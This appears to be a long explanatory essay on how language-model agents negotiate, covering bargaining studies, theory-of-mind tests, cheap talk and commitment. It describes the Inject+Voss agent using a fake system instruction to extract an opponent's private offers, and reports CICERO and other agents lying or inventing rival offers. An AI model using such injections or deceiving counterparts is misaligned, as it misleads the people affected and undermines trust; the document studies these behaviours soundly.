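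In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted and advice on bargaining, such as never giving away something the other side values without getting something back. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

| Who had the list | Qwen3: buyer, seller | Qwen3: no deal | DeepSeek-R1: buyer, seller | DeepSeek-R1: no deal |
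|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650, 0.446 | 13% | 0.640, 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer | 0.666, 0.440 | 12% | 0.627, 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller | 0.719, 0.402 | 22% | 0.710, 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729, 0.419 | 14% | 0.681, 0.440 | 8% |

With Qwen3, the two sides' joint utility rose from 1.096 when neither had the list to 1.148 when both did, so the information helped somewhat. But it did not reliably benefit the side that had it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.07 with both models, the clearest change in the table. The seller's score fell by 0.044 with Qwen3 and 0.016 with DeepSeek-R1, but either drop could be due to chance.

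The averages appear to cover only completed deals, and more of the Qwen3 negotiations failed when only the seller had the list. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, the buyer no longer gains when only the seller has the list (0.56 compared with 0.57), and the seller's loss grows (0.31 compared with 0.39).

Misunderstanding the list was not the main problem. The researchers had another language model read the agents' written reasoning and extract what each agent believed about the other side. Before any offer, one informed buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred sedans and liked annual servicing. The informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so their accuracy mostly shows that they had read the prompts. Agents without the list were also more accurate than chance.

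The agents had trouble with concessions. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same move. When the two sides wanted different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or servicing, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a better price for it, with an average difference of under $1,000. Buyers were less consistent. Those based on Qwen3 tended to hold back what the seller wanted, while those based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to give it.

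### The first price named

In 123 Qwen3 negotiations over sedans, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first number they hear. The models may have learned this tendency from human text.

In Rubinstein's model, the opening price has no such effect, because the responder compares the offer with what refusing would bring. Under private information, some response to the opening price is reasonable, since a high asking price can indicate a high minimum. But if opening prices had revealed much about sellers' priorities, final prices should have matched those priorities, and they didn't. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so part of the correlation could have another cause. For example, stubborn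 negotiators may both open with more extreme prices and concede less.

### A template for trading concessions

The Salesforce researchers then tried to make the agents bargain more deliberately. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return, and combine them into a package. This should have discouraged one-sided concessions, but the deals did not improve. Among informed Qwen3 agents, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The completed deals were no closer to Pareto efficiency, and any movement towards the Nash solution was within the margin of error. Results for DeepSeek-R1 were similar, with a smaller rise in failures.

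In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for $7,000 for its old car. The seller answered that it could include the accessories, but only if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal makes sense alone, but the second undoes the first, and neither agent was working towards a particular final contract. The agents filled in the template at each turn, but they also needed to work out where a series of offers would lead.

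The set-up probably made the agents concede more than they needed to. The agents were told in their prompts that making a deal was important and that any deal above their limit, the worst contract they were allowed to sign, was better than none. Their preferences came as ranked lists with labels such as "critical" and "flexible", which are hard to add up when comparing two packages of ten terms. But both sides had the same instructions, so the instructions explain why the agents generally conceded too much better than they explain why sellers conceded more than buyers.

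### Whether stronger models do better

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from the first half of 2025, and at least one newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, has made better use of information about the other side. It did so when Zhang and colleagues told it the simulated party's actual traits, but correct probabilities hardly helped it. A ranked list of priorities is a kind of information somewhere between those two. The test also involved only a price, so it doesn't show how a newer model would handle ten terms.

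Anchoring is harder to rule out. In the Project Deal marketplace, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 traded employees' belongings. Aggressive sellers got higher prices only because they opened higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. But a high opening can also work without anchoring, since a seller who starts at $60 has more room to come down than one who starts at $40.

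*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on trading across several terms. It uses exercises from business-school negotiation courses, in which two parties with private scores and private alternatives exchange up to six rounds of messages. In a job negotiation with several terms, the researchers compared 23 pairs of MBA students with pairs made up of two copies of the same model. They measured each pair's combined gain as a share of the maximum possible.

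| Negotiators | Share of possible gain | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| MBA students | 87.4% | not tested |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without extra help, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, so language models are not inherently unable to find good trades across several terms. Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse than the students, so a later release date did not guarantee a better result. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because copies of one model may understand each other more easily than two students do.

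The scaffold in the last column is software that guides a model through the negotiation. Zhu and colleagues based it on shared intentionality, the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for people's ability to form joint goals and keep track of one another's perspective. One part keeps a running account of the negotiation and of what the other side seems to want. The other sets goals and tactics for each round. The scaffold helped several of the weaker models a lot but hardly helped the strongest. No model using it did significantly worse than the students.

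Unlike the Salesforce template, the scaffold carries an account of the other side from one round to the next. This could explain why it helped and the template didn't. But the two studies used different models and exercises, and nobody tested the scaffold and the template side by side.

The scaffold also had the drawback of giving models more text to deal with. In negotiations with several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating what a contract was worth to it fell from 80 to 57 per cent. Some models could not do these calculations reliably. GPT-4.1 got them right 5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for GPT-5. But arithmetic can't fully explain how well models negotiated, because Grok 3 found nearly all the available gains with the scaffold, even though its calculations were right only 15 per cent of the time without it.

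### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate directly with GPT-5. In the first exercise, students sold a small property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the gain and the students 39.7 per cent. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students both with and without the scaffold, and the difference the scaffold made could easily be due to chance. The student was always the seller, so part of GPT-5's lead could come from an advantage in the buyer's role.

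The second exercise was a hiring negotiation with several terms. Students had just received coaching on this kind of bargaining, and GPT-5 used the scaffold. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8 per cent and GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few sessions, either side could have a moderate advantage that went undetected.

The students came from a single business school and were playing for course credit and a lottery prize, but Zhu and colleagues cite research finding that trained students bargain about as well as professionals. If that is right, GPT-5 is already a strong price negotiator. The hiring exercise was the closest one here to the situation in the Salesforce study, where the seller conceded term after term. GPT-5 was competitive in that exercise but did not win.

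### A tournament of prompts

Negotiators who can't train a model can still write instructions for one. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then played 180,098 negotiations, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2026.

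GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, which covers friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, which covers firmness and pressing one's own interests. An agent can score high on both. The researchers then estimated how each rating related to the results:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + error

Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more for themselves, and in the rental and employment negotiations they also created more value for the two sides together. Both gains came from reaching agreement more often. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. For example, a hypothetical agent that closes 90 per cent of its negotiations for 50 points each averages 45 points, while one that closes 60 per cent for 65 points each averages 39.

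The study measures an association, since nobody assigned warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. Two agents described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) at least fit the explanation. The Art of the Deal had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Therapist 2.0, which did well on every measure, had instructions to build rapport above all and then use everything it had learned to extract value from the deal.

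Before each negotiation, NegoMate, the overall winner, reasoned through its role and objectives, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent whose prompt earned the most points in the rental and employment negotiations prepared in the same way. That agent also examined the other side's likely priorities and kept its reasoning hidden. Advice to prepare is decades old, but few people would follow it thoroughly before each of nearly 400 negotiations.

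Another agent, Inject+Voss, used a prompt injection, a message that a language model mistakes for a legitimate instruction. This tactic would rarely work on a person. Inject+Voss sent what looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening one to its best and final, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. When the other agent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them. The method worked very well for claiming value because it exposed the private information that makes bargaining difficult. But Inject+Voss's opponents were among the least satisfied in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking.

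### Why the results can all be true

An agent's gain per deal is itself the joint gain times the agent's share of it, so its average gain has roughly three parts:

average gain ≈ deal rate × size of the joint gain × the agent's share of it

The studies measured different factors of this product. Warmth in the competition raised the deal rate, and the scaffold in *PieArena* raised the joint gain. In the property sale, GPT-5 outperformed the students by getting a larger share. In the Salesforce experiment, an informed agent should have increased its share but didn't.

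A model can be good at one part of bargaining and poor at another. Without the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 found less joint gain with a copy of itself than the students found with each other. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that, against the 12 other models, it was the best at claiming a share when there were several terms, though its lead over the next few was within the margin of error. When the models negotiated only a price, it came 11th of 13. GPT-5 came first on price and fourth on several terms.

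How well a bargaining style works also depends on the opponent. A seller that accommodates buyers does poorly against a copy of the same model that holds firm, as in the Qwen3 negotiations. Among agents that walk away when pressured, accommodating the other side can work better because it saves deals that a harder agent would lose. By contrast, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) describes a market in which programs that applied Bayes' rule earned more than 216 people or several leading language models, even though others often rejected the programs' aggressive proposals. The people and the language models earned similar amounts, but the language models bargained more conservatively.

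The competition compared prompts, so it can't show how much the underlying model matters. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more in retail price negotiations. Yale University has also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner. The analysis seems to be separate from *PieArena*, which also comes largely from Yale but covers 13 models and more than 25,000 negotiations.

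Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters between AI agents, and they expect the effect of warmth to change when the parties meet again and remember each other. The effect could grow, since a pleasant first deal makes a second more likely. But if a seller concedes a little in each deal to avoid a breakdown, its regular customers learn to threaten to walk away, much as staff learned to ask Anthropic's shopkeeper agent for discounts.

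## Beliefs about beliefs, bluffing and credible promises

A regular customer who threatens to walk away may mean it, or he may be bluffing because he has noticed that the seller gives in to threats. To tell which, the seller has to consider both what he wants and what he believes about her. If she refuses, she has to make him believe she won't give in, which is hard if he has seen her back down before.

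### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

When people use theory of mind to work out what others believe and want, their thoughts can be nested, and de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, define a thought's order as the number of mental states inside it. The bicycle seller might have these thoughts:

- Order 0: the brakes are worn.
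- Order 1: the buyer believes the brakes are worn.
- Order 2: the buyer believes that I think the brakes are fine.
- Order 3: the buyer wants me to think that he believes the brakes are worn.

The third-order thought describes a possible bluff, in which the buyer complains about the brakes to bring down the price, though they don't worry him. People can go further, and Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that they can manage at least seven levels.

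The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Someone who answers from their own knowledge will wrongly say under the couch. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if she had watched Anne move the sandwich, the same answer would be right. In a second-order version, the question is what one character thinks another believes.

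False beliefs matter in bargaining too. Suppose Ana has an offer from another supplier and Ben doesn't know about it. He will base his next offer on the belief that she has no alternative. An agent that predicts his offer from the facts will expect a more generous offer than he makes, and may overlook telling him about the other supplier's offer.

### Why more levels do not always help

Level-k theory describes how many steps of this reasoning people take when they choose. A level-0 player follows a habit or picks at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

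In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel published a well-known experiment on this, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22 and a level-3 player picks 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. Nagel's participants averaged about 37 in the first round, so the winning number was about 24. A level-2 player would have come very close, but a player who chose 0 would have been far off.

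In rock-paper-scissors, a player can lose by reasoning one level too deep. If a level-0 player always plays rock, a level-1 player answers with paper and wins. A level-2 player expects paper and plays scissors, which loses to rock. The best depth is one level above the opponent's, so a player has to estimate how deeply the opponent reasons.

Deeper reasoning can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two firms play the Prisoner's Dilemma five times and know that the fifth round is the last. Neither gains by cooperating in the fifth round, because the other has no later round in which to reward it. A firm that knows the other will reason this way gains nothing by cooperating in the fourth round either, and each further level of belief rules out cooperation one round earlier. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this argument cannot rule out cooperation in every round if the firms share fewer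 levels of knowledge than there are rounds.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and language models reason about an opponent at the right depth. Participants played a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against programs of level 0, 1 and 2, for 40 rounds per opponent. People adapted well to the level-0 program but not to the level-2 program. GPT-5 adapted to all three, scored higher than people against each, and did better the more sophisticated its opponent was. However, people had three seconds for each choice and met all three programs in turn, while each copy of GPT-5 met only one, with no time limit. The results show that GPT-5 can adjust its depth of reasoning, but they exaggerate its lead over a person with time to think.

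In a second game, weaker models earned much more when told to consider the opponent. The player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while a program plays the employer and chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds and earned 0.37 points per round, compared with 0.55 for people. When prompted to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 0.56. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings by more than half, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. Part of the benefit probably came from the model varying its choices, since groups that switched more often also tended to earn more.

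### Altered versions of familiar tests

Early claims about theory of mind in language models rested on the false-belief task. In a study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Small changes to the tasks could undo such success. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how in 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original but often missed the change.

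Newer models handle the standard false-belief task almost perfectly. In one experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a character has a false belief about which container holds an object. GPT-5 assigned close to 100 per cent probability to the container she believed held it, while GPT-4o-mini assigned only 12 to 35 per cent.

De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered tasks that could not have been in the models' training data, and tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude on them. These models did much better than GPT-3 had on earlier altered tasks, but nearly all of them failed two of the alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is at school Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude identified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower was presumably lying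 on top of the suitcase, where Adu would see it as he came in. De Haan and colleagues think this is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

Claude did better on the other altered tasks when it reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, it said that a man who had himself packed toys into a box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe the box held shoes. It corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doubt that it gives them a new ability. The tests contain only a few stories of each kind, so they are better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often models fail.

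A negotiator also has to influence beliefs, often by choosing what others see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task by putting the model inside the scene and asking it to give characters certain beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For instance, the model could give a character a false belief by letting her see where an object was, sending her out of the room and then moving it.

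GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, whose results varied less from one setting to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about the same situation. GPT-5 showed no clear gap. The models and the human participants all found true beliefs easier to create than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive signal for alignment. The signal is weak, because creating a false belief also requires hiding something, and that extra difficulty can explain the difference even if the models are not reluctant to deceive.

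### What a pass shows

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the answers people give, or reaching them by the kind of computation people use. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees its reflection and touches a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test could still be a good one for children. A model can likewise match people's answers using a different kind of computation, and alterations such as the transparent bag are meant to detect this.

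*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small models that read false-belief stories. Researchers could use the models' internal activity to recover separately what the character believed and what was true. The models therefore keep some record of both, but this doesn't show that they use it.

De Haan and colleagues agree with Turing that an agent that acts as if it has a skill can be treated as having it. That is reasonable for a negotiating agent, whose principal cares about results, not the computation behind them. But the agent then has to be judged on what it does as well as what it predicts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting others, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that repeated a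 single move. The largest Llama 2 model predicted the next move correctly 97 per cent of the time but played about as well as someone choosing at random. It would have won nearly every round if it had acted on its predictions.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and GPT-5's success against the level-k programs suggests that the gap has since narrowed in simple games. The gap still appears in bargaining, where Claude Opus 4.7 hardly improved after it was given correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits.

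### How possible bluffing weakens a claim

The methods for inferring preferences mostly assumed that people speak and choose sincerely. Suppose a buyer says he cares only about price, and the seller's agent initially thought he was equally likely to care about price or speed. If 90 per cent of price-minded buyers would say this and only 10 per cent of speed-minded buyers would, the agent's belief that he cares about price rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9. But speed-minded buyers may say the same thing to get a discount. If 60 per cent of them would, the belief rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If 90 per cent of them would, it stays at 0.5.

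The words are the same in all three cases, so an agent cannot tell how credible they are by reading them more closely. It needs to estimate how often people in this buyer's position bluff, which depends on what they would gain by bluffing. For example, if a seller gives a discount to everyone who mentions price, most buyers will soon mention it.

The agent can ask for evidence that is harder to fake. It might offer $10 off to a buyer who will wait three weeks for delivery. If 90 per cent of price-minded buyers would accept and only 20 per cent of those in a hurry, acceptance multiplies the odds that the buyer is price-minded by 4.5 and raises the agent's belief from 0.6 to 0.87. Economists call accepting such an offer a costly signal, because a buyer in a hurry can fake it only by waiting three weeks.

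### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk means messages that are free to send and bind nobody. They can still carry information if the parties' interests partly agree, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much.

Suppose a car needs some amount of work, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete overhaul), with all amounts equally likely. A mechanic inspects the car and tells the owner how much work it needs. The owner wants to pay for exactly the amount needed, while the mechanic would like 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the work done and the amount he prefers.

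If the owner believed exact reports, the mechanic would add 0.1 to each. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the mechanic would then have a reason to add more. Exact reports therefore can't last, but a vaguer report can. Let the mechanic say "minor" if the car needs less than *x* and "major" if it needs more. An owner who hears "minor" pays for the average of that range, *x*/2, and one who hears "major" pays for (1 + *x*)/2. When the car needs exactly *x*, the mechanic must have no preference between the two words. The amount he wants, *x* + 0.1, must then lie halfway between the two responses:

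*x* + 0.1 = ½ · [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2]

This gives *x* = 0.3, so the owner pays for 0.15 or 0.65. If the car needs 0.2, the mechanic wants 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "minor".

A third word would not help. For the mechanic to have no preference between neighbouring words at each boundary, every range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, which is four times his bias. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven words could be informative, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, none can be. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the owner ignores everything the mechanic says.

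The mechanic loses from this too. Exact reports would cut the owner's average loss from 0.031 with two messages to zero, and the mechanic's from 0.041 to 0.01. Before seeing the car, he would commit to complete honesty if he could, but once he has seen it, he does better to exaggerate. More fluent talk doesn't solve this problem, because the owner can understand every word and still have no reason to believe an exact figure.

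### Promises that are cheap to break

A promise can fail even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose the bicycle buyer has to send $90 before the seller ships the bicycle, and both know that she would accept as little as $80 and he would pay as much as $100. If she ships it, each gains $10. If she keeps both the bicycle and the money, she gains $90 and he loses $90. She can promise to ship it, but he can see that she will prefer to keep it once she has the money, so he doesn't pay and both miss out on the $10 gain.

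This is a commitment problem. Solving it takes a commitment, a step that makes it costly or impossible to go back on a promise or threat. Cheating is worth $80 more to the seller than shipping, and several devices can remove that temptation:

- A contract can impose a penalty. Any certain penalty above $80 makes shipping the better choice.
- Reputation makes cheating cost her future sales. If each sale earns $10 and cheating once would end them all, honesty pays when 10δ/(1 − δ) is at least 80, where δ is how much the next sale counts compared with the present one. That requires δ of at least 0.89.
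- She can delegate the decision. If an escrow service holds the $90 until the bicycle arrives, she no longer has an opportunity to keep both.

The type of commitment also matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the bicycle game, if the seller commits to giving way whatever the buyer does, he does best by holding firm, which gets him 1.5. If she can commit to giving way only if he does, he gets 1 for giving way and 0 for holding firm, so both give way. Dafoe and colleagues think such conditional commitments are much more powerful but usually harder to make, and that most of the ones in use need the consent of several parties, as a contract does.

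Software could make some commitments easier. For example, a program can release a payment automatically when a delivery arrives, whatever either side says. A language model agent doesn't keep commitments this reliably by default. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent soon abandoned its plan to stop offering discount codes, so its customers had little reason to believe its next refusal. A model trained to be agreeable may need separate software to enforce its limits before others will take them seriously.

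### Threats, coercion and exclusion

The devices that make promises believable also make threats believable. In Rubinstein's model, the buyer could ignore the seller's announcement that she would never take less than $99. Suppose she first signs a contract to pay a friend $50 if she sells for less than $99. Selling at $90 would now leave her with $40, which is less than the bicycle is worth to her, so she will refuse. A buyer who sees the contract does best to pay $99. Compared with a sale at $90, the contract moves $9 from him to her and creates no value. If he has meanwhile bound himself to pay no more than $81, there is no sale.

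Dafoe and colleagues raise this as a general concern about making machines better at cooperation. Coercion, which they define as trying to get something from another party through threats or force, draws on the same capacities as cooperation. An agent that understands what people want also knows what they fear to lose. To communicate well with people whose interests differ from its own, it must learn to send messages they will believe, and a deceiver needs that skill too.

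A second danger is that cooperation can harm those it excludes. When firms cooperate to fix prices, their customers pay more. Dafoe and colleagues cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of such collusion even if the firms never communicate.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose, as a starting hypothesis, that large and widespread gains in cooperative skill are good on the whole. The people who cooperate benefit directly, while gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both improve stay evenly matched. The argument depends on the gains being widespread. If a company has a strong agent and its customers have weak ones or none, little offsets the company's coercive advantage. They also ask whether some tools favour cooperation. Contracts might, because both sides have to agree to them, whereas the seller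 can sign the agreement with her friend without asking the buyer.

### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Meta's researchers described their Diplomacy program CICERO as largely honest. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and three co-authors disputed this in their survey *AI deception* (2024). They cite a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England seemed convinced, it told Germany so. In another game, a technical failure silenced CICERO for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

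The two sides partly mean different things by honesty. CICERO's designers tied its messages to the orders it was planning, which guards against one kind of lie. Park and his co-authors count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth, whatever the system was planning when it wrote the message. By that standard, a filter that blocks messages harmful to CICERO's position is suspect, because it tends to block warnings of an attack.

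The examples also show how dishonesty can arise in a system designed to avoid it. The check on CICERO's messages covered the current turn's moves, so it probably missed a promise about what France would do if somebody attacked later. CICERO also replanned after every message, and nothing in its planning discouraged breaking promises, so it could intend to keep a promise when it sent it and break it minutes later. Its excuse about being on the phone with a girlfriend came from imitating people who vanish from a game, and producing it required no plan. Park and his co-authors are right that other players could not safely rely on CICERO's word. It is harder to establish whether CICERO intended to deceive them, and the phone call excuse suggests that it could often mislead them without intending to.

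### How often negotiating agents lie

Measuring lies requires separating them from mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first tests the model's knowledge in a neutral setting, then counts a false claim to a customer as deception only if the model has shown that it knows the truth. This test would miss a model that misleads someone with true statements. In one measure in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a second language model estimates how each message changes the listener's beliefs. This measure is closer to the definition that Park and his co-authors use.

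In the *PieArena* negotiations, a language model judge that did not know which model it was reading looked for lies, and the researchers checked such judgments against human ones. Zhu and colleagues report these rates for models negotiating without the scaffold:

| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% |
| Grok 3 | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% |

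Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gain. Each one-unit increase in the difference between their lie rates was associated with a share 3.2 percentage points larger. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, which seems the most natural reading, then lying 30 percentage points more often than the opponent was associated with only about one extra percentage point of the gain. Grok 4 got competitive results with the lowest lie rate in the table, so frequent lying is not necessary for bargaining well. Nobody varied the lying experimentally, so the association may arise because models that lie more are also tougher negotiators in other ways.

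In the simulated house sales of *LLM Rationalis?*, some models invented alternatives, and o4-mini did so most. It is natural for a system that imitates people to invent rival offers, since human hagglers do too. Incentives add to the problem. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral versions of 1,532 professional tasks with versions that add pressure, rewards, opportunity or conflicting demands. The additions made all nine leading models more deceptive, including those that rarely deceived otherwise. The tasks are not specifically negotiations, but an agent with a target price and a deadline faces several of these conditions at once.

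A lie that helps an agent in a single negotiation can hurt it later if the other side learns to expect lies. Once buyers know that a model invents rival offers, they will believe its real ones less, by the same calculation that lowered a belief from 0.9 to 0.6. One model may also negotiate for thousands of principals, so buyers might not believe a seller's agent when she really does have another offer, because other copies of it lied to other people.

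## Agreements people reach without discussing them

Before a buyer can believe or doubt a message, he and the sender have to understand it the same way. With ordinary words this happens so smoothly that people rarely notice it, but gestures show how much it involves. Chater describes two colleagues at a conference, whom we can call Rosa and Nadia. Rosa is chatting in a crowded hall when she sees Nadia arrive. She waves, points to her name badge and gestures through the crowd. Nadia smiles, points the same way and sets off for the registration desk.

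This works only if both assume that Rosa wants to help, that Nadia has just arrived and needs to register, that people collect their badges at the desk, and that Nadia can't see the desk. In an empty room, where Nadia could see the desk, the same gesture would look like an officious order to register. If Rosa had just changed universities, Nadia might think she was pointing to the new name on her badge.

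Nadia also has to respond. If she has already registered, she can smile and hold up her conference pack to show that she understood and why she isn't going to the desk. If she just smiled and stayed where she was, Rosa would probably repeat the gesture.

If Rosa was really waving to somebody behind Nadia, Nadia would still learn where the desk was, but both would be embarrassed when they noticed the mistake. Chater takes this to show that communicating requires more than passing on information. The message has to be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

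### Predicting someone who is predicting you

*The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) argues that it is circular to explain unspoken agreements by saying that each person predicts the other and responds accordingly. Suppose an author hands a colleague her new book, either as a gift or just for him to look at. He tries to work out which she means, while she tries to work out how he will take it, so each prediction depends on the other. She could drop a hint by waving the book about casually, but then they would have to agree on what the hint means.

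The Hi-Lo game reduces the problem to two choices. Two players choose High or Low without communicating, and they win something only if their choices match:

| | Other player: High | Other player: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. Each player should choose whatever they expect the other to choose, but best-reply reasoning alone isn't enough to work out which choice to expect. Yet people overwhelmingly choose High, according to *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014).

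### What the parties would have agreed

Misyak and Chater propose that people ask a different question. Instead of trying to predict each other, they work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate openly, and then act on it. This is virtual bargaining, and it has three steps:

1. **Find the feasible agreements.** An agreement gives each party a strategy. It is feasible if neither party can gain at the other's expense by departing from it. Every Nash equilibrium is feasible, because nobody can gain by departing from one at all, but some other agreements are feasible too.
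2. **Select the best one.** The provisional rule is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of gains.
3. **Play one's own part.** Each party expects the other to have reached the same conclusion, so no messages are necessary.

Suppose that without an agreement, the players in Hi-Lo would fall back on the equilibrium in which each chooses High a third of the time and averages 0.67. If they agree on High, each gains 1.33 over that average, and the product of their gains is 1.78. If they agree on Low, the product is only 0.11.

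In *Unwritten rules*, Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) limit the theory to cases where the outcome of the imagined negotiation is common knowledge. When the outcome isn't obvious, they expect people to start talking. They also expect whatever matters in real bargaining to matter here, including power, so a virtual bargain can be unfair. For example, if a despot and a servant have to carry a table, the servant will walk round to the far end without being told.

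An unspoken agreement can also go wrong if one party knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the end nearest the despot is sticky with fresh paint and only she has noticed. The servant will leave that end to her because it is closer. If she looks pointedly at the paint and he follows her gaze, the paint becomes common knowledge and he goes round to take that end himself.

### A mark that reverses its meaning

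Chater describes a signalling game that Misyak and other researchers used to test this sort of reasoning. Each of three boxes contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them many. One player, the sender, knows what is in each box and can put one token on one of them. The other player, the receiver, then decides which boxes to open.

When both players know that the three boxes hold one banana and two scorpions, the sender marks the box with the banana. When they know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once to marking the box with the scorpion, and receivers open the other two. The players get a new anonymous partner every time, so no pair can develop a code. They would have agreed to mark the scorpion if they could have discussed it, because that lets the receiver find both bananas.

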